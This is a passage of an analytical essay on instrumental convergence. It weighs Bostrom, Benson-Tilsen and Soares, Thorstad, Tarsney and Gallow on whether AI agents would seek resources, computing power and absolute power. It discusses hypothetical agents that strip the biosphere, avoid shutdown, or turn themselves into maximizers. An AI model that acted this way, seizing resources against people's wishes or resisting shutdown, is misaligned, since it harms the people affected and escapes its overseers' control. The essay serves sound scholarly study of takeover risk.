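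### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom applies the argument to an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or one of the paperclips may not meet the specifications. So it runs a test, corrects any mistake it finds, and tests again. Each test helps less than the one before, but if testing has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep testing and acquiring the resources to test with.

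Much depends on the condition that testing costs nothing, as the limit on the expected number of computations shows. Suppose the agent's remaining doubt is one in a billion, and each test costs it 10⁻¹², with both figures measured against full success. Perfect information would let the agent correct any mistake, so it is worth at most 10⁻⁹. The expected number of tests is therefore at most

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻¹² = 1,000

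The agent would probably run far fewer tests. If each test catches half of the mistakes that the earlier ones missed, test number k raises the chance of success by 10⁻⁹/2^k. Only the first nine tests add more to that chance than running them takes away.

| Cost per test | Limit on the expected number | Tests worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 9 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 million | 19 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 billion | 29 |
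| zero | none | no end |

Making each test a thousand times cheaper adds only ten tests. The number becomes unlimited only as the cost goes to zero.

An agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips doesn't mind using up steel, energy or a million years, so testing has a downside for it only if it puts the paperclips at risk. A machine that handles them might bend one, or the search for materials might provoke somebody to destroy them. As long as other people are around, the agent would have trouble keeping that risk below one in a trillion per test. A singleton might manage it, and might even make the paperclips safer by guarding them while it tests. Bostrom's example therefore holds, but it holds because this agent loses nothing it values by continuing to test. An agent with an equally modest goal and a deadline, or a dislike of waste, would stop.

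The agent also has no reason to test a doubt that no instrument could settle. If it suspects that its own senses or memory are faulty, counting again with the same senses won't help much, but it might build different instruments.

A designer could give the agent a reason to stop building by subtracting a tiny amount of utility for each unit of resources it uses. But the deduction would also have to cover resources used by other machines the agent builds. A designer could instead build a "satisficer", an agent that stops once its expected result is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of one that values every paperclip equally and aims for an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has no reason to count them again. But it may be willing to reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer.

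### Cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved a formal version of this argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and its actions can use up or produce resources. Resources can be energy, matter, or technology, such as the means to travel to distant regions. The agent gets some utility from the final state of each region when it halts, and it chooses the plan with the highest total.

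Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces something extra. Their example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first but later returns it. A *free lunch* needs no resources to start. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility is the same whatever state the region ends up in.

They prove three theorems:

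- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves free the resources needed for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with nothing from the region. Then every best plan takes resources from the region.
- **Theorem 3.** The same is true when the agent cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the difference between the region's best and worst states.

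For example, suppose an agent can achieve 100 units of utility elsewhere without touching a region, and 110 with the region's resources. If the region itself is worth between 0 and 5 units, leaving it alone gives the agent at most 105, while taking its resources gives at least 110, so the agent takes them. If the region is worth between 0 and 15 units, Theorem 3 doesn't determine whether the agent takes them, and the answer depends on how much damage the agent would do.

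The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which every region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, which leaves that digit permanently disordered. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions count for more than others. If people live in a region that counts for nothing, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to improve, the agent burns all or all but one of the digits in that region. It may also burn digits in a region that does count. Given a single region of ten 0s, it would burn five to turn the other five into 1s, whatever the people there wanted.

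Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square meter of land on Earth receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that living things on it store another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, about ten days' worth of sunlight. They argue that the much larger supply of energy an AI could find in space wouldn't be enough to make people safe, because the AI could take that energy and strip the biosphere as well. Anyone who disagrees would have to show that stripping the biosphere uses more resources than it yields, which is hard to believe when people have benefited from doing it for so long.

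This is a good answer to anyone who expects abundance elsewhere to protect us. But an agent that already controlled the rest of the Sun's output would gain very little by also taking the sunlight that falls on land, which is about one part in 20 billion of the total. If its utility were proportional to the energy it used, and it valued an intact biosphere even a ten-billionth as much as everything it could do with the Sun, it would lose by stripping the Earth. An agent that hadn't yet left the Earth would be more dangerous in this respect, because the biosphere would be a much larger share of the energy within its reach.

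### What the theorems leave out

The agent in these theorems loses nothing by waiting, because its utility depends only on the final state. Getting lunch after a million years is as good as getting it after a day. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the milk. A utility function that depends only on the final state can't represent this goal unless the state records when the milk arrived.

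The definition of a cheap lunch also leaves out delay. It requires every step to give back what it used, so a solar panel that takes a year to return the energy used to build it counts as a cheap lunch only if a time step lasts at least a year. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates the model with utility added up over all the time steps. Delay would matter in that version, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares didn't use it.

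Benson-Tilsen and Soares also leave little room for resistance. In their model, what happens in a region depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there. People whose region the agent is stripping therefore can't respond by attacking its machines in another region, and the agent can't lose more in a region than it put in. In reality, an agent that breaks into one data center may lose all its others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that they can include other agents only by assuming that the agent already knows how to predict them. They mention that states in which the agent permanently loses the ability to act could be added, but call such additions ad hoc.

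Their agent trades with people as long as trade gets it more than force would. They think it's reasonable to expect this only while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The model's main limitation for the question of computing power is that its agent is unbounded. The agent finds the best plan without doing any computation, so it has no use for a computer that would help it decide. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of a bounded agent might reveal an incentive to acquire computing power. Such a model would also have to include the resources spent searching for cheap lunches, which could exceed what some of the lunches are worth.

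Even where the assumptions hold, Theorem 2 doesn't imply that the agent takes everything. Its conclusion is satisfied if the agent takes something useful from a region once and then leaves. The agent in the toy universe strips whole regions because every digit yields the same energy and is equally easy to burn. If each further unit were harder to get, the agent would stop when the next one wasn't worth the effort.

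Thorstad's complaint is different. He thinks the theorems about indifferent agents are true but unsurprising. For example, he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans, and he grinds them every morning. The theorems don't help us find out whether AIs will care as little about us, which is what we need to know. In the toy universe, the weight of each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it.

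In the toy universe, an agent that gives the human region a large weight still rearranges it, which helps the people there only if the agent values the same things they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human values are too complicated for an agent to share them by default. They may be right, but the theorems don't prove it, so the case for danger depends on a separate claim about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

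### From useful to catastrophic

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad separates what would help an agent from what it would pursue, and also considers how far it would go. A prediction of catastrophe requires many agents to pursue resources so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Most people want some money, but very few try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the idea rather unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

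The same distinctions apply to computing power. Almost any agent would accept a faster chip if it were free. Fewer would give up a year's work to get one, and fewer still would seize the world's chip factories. With the stopping rules for an agent with a deadline, we can calculate how much hardware it would want. For example, an agent that has ten years left and whose hardware doubles every year wants 377 times the hardware it started with. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much it started with and whose hardware it takes.

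Defenders of the argument can reply that people hold back because they have many goals, and a maximizer with a single goal would have no such reason. Thorstad answers that we shouldn't expect an advanced AI to be so single-minded. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it said no and gave the right moral reasons.

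This shows that a system can understand that people don't want it to pursue a goal regardless of the consequences. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task when it could acquire real resources. Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that anyone who expects an AI to lack the motivation has to give reasons. That is reasonable, but assuming that an AI will have the motivation also requires an argument.

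Thorstad also criticizes Alexander Turner and colleagues' attempt to predict behavior by counting goals. They proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards to situations favor keeping options open. Since a shut-down agent has no options, they expected most agents to avoid being shut down, and they conjectured that agents would also tend to accumulate resources. Thorstad replaces the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. By the same counting method, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there. If that seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are so alike, then the number of options isn't a good guide to what an agent will do. A bigger computer also gives its owner more options, but they matter only if the owner cares about the differences between them.

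### When options can't be ranked by power

Tarsney defends a more careful version of the thesis, for agents whose goals we don't know. In his terms, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If extra computing power would let an agent shift a little more probability toward any outcome it chose, whatever it can already do, then every such agent would be better off with it and would accept at least some small risk to get it.

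Tarsney admits this idealizes real choices, which nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. We can't rank some pairs of options by power unless we know more about the agent's goal.

His proof compares two situations, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

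| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | **1** | 0.92 |
| Reach one good outcome | 0.11 | **0.25** |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the few outcomes it dislikes, so it might spend its budget on backup systems. One that is hard to please wants to make a rare success more likely, and might buy a computer for ambitious research instead. We can't say which situation offers more power unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

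The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Most maximizers would therefore find it tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to risk or sacrifice too much to get it. In a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power, and those who seek it run great risks and give up a quiet life. Tarsney concludes that we may learn little from convergence about AIs that live in such a world.

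This supports seeking power more than it supports acquiring hardware forever. An agent that could already bring about any outcome with certainty would gain nothing from another computer. Tarsney assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, so at some point the agent has enough. This assumption doesn't hold for the pi calculator if there is always another digit to calculate.

### An agent with random desires

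Gallow is more skeptical. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Sia might want to calculate pi or put the Nike logo on the Moon. He grants that many things would be valuable for Sia to have, but argues that this doesn't make them rational to pursue. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

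A common response is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about Sia's desires. The objection is only partly right, because better technology can reduce the steel and energy needed for a computer, whatever its owner wants. But how much the steel or the delay matters depends on the goal. The agent fetching milk loses by every minute of delay, however intelligent it is. Bostrom's premise about low costs is therefore safest for agents that value time and materials only as means to something else.

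Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is consistent with Tarsney, who compares situations by the choices they leave open, because a single choice leaves no further choices. Gallow also lets Sia care about how it reaches an outcome. An agent that wants digits of pi might dislike pausing its calculations to seize more matter. For all we know, Sia is as likely to dislike building computers as to like it.

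Gallow does find that when Sia has to make a series of choices, it is biased toward keeping its present desires and toward actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for ten days. If it knows all the prizes in advance and its desires are random, there is a 10% chance that today's prize is its favorite, so it waits with a probability of 90%. This looks much like the agent that keeps building because a larger stock will let it do more.

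But a bias toward having more choices doesn't necessarily favor acquiring resources, or even staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so random desires favor it. Gallow also finds a bias toward actions that leave less to chance. This may count against cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't predict what it will decide after becoming more intelligent.

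Gallow dismisses the claim that power is worth having when getting it requires no sacrifice, because the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results aren't trivial, since they imply that an agent would run a real risk to gain power. On the point about preferences over actions, he argues that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. These possibilities should roughly cancel out, so the agent may still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

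Gallow could accept much of this, since the bias toward later choices that he describes is similar. He would still deny that it makes catastrophe likely, because a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either. Tarsney, by contrast, argues from the same kind of uncertainty that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent tends to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Neither claims that real AIs will have random goals, so better predictions would have to come from evidence about what goals training produces.

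### Agents for which acquisition isn't cheap

Bostrom himself concedes that agents may often find it not worth using any of their present resources to get more if they lack the technology to acquire resources efficiently or to turn raw matter into anything useful. He adds that the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power.

This is a large concession, because every agent today faces those conditions. A new chip factory takes four or five years to build, and other people own the land, the power supply and most of the existing chips. The argument for endless acquisition therefore applies only to an agent that has already overcome these obstacles.

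However, if an agent at an earlier stage expects resources to become cheap eventually, part of the value of building now is the chance to reach that later stage. The value of this chance depends on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent could trade half of what it would otherwise achieve for a 1% chance of multiplying its resources a billionfold. The pi calculator should accept, because its expected number of digits rises about ten-millionfold. An agent that has nearly finished its 32 paperclips should refuse, because it would risk failing for resources it hardly needs.
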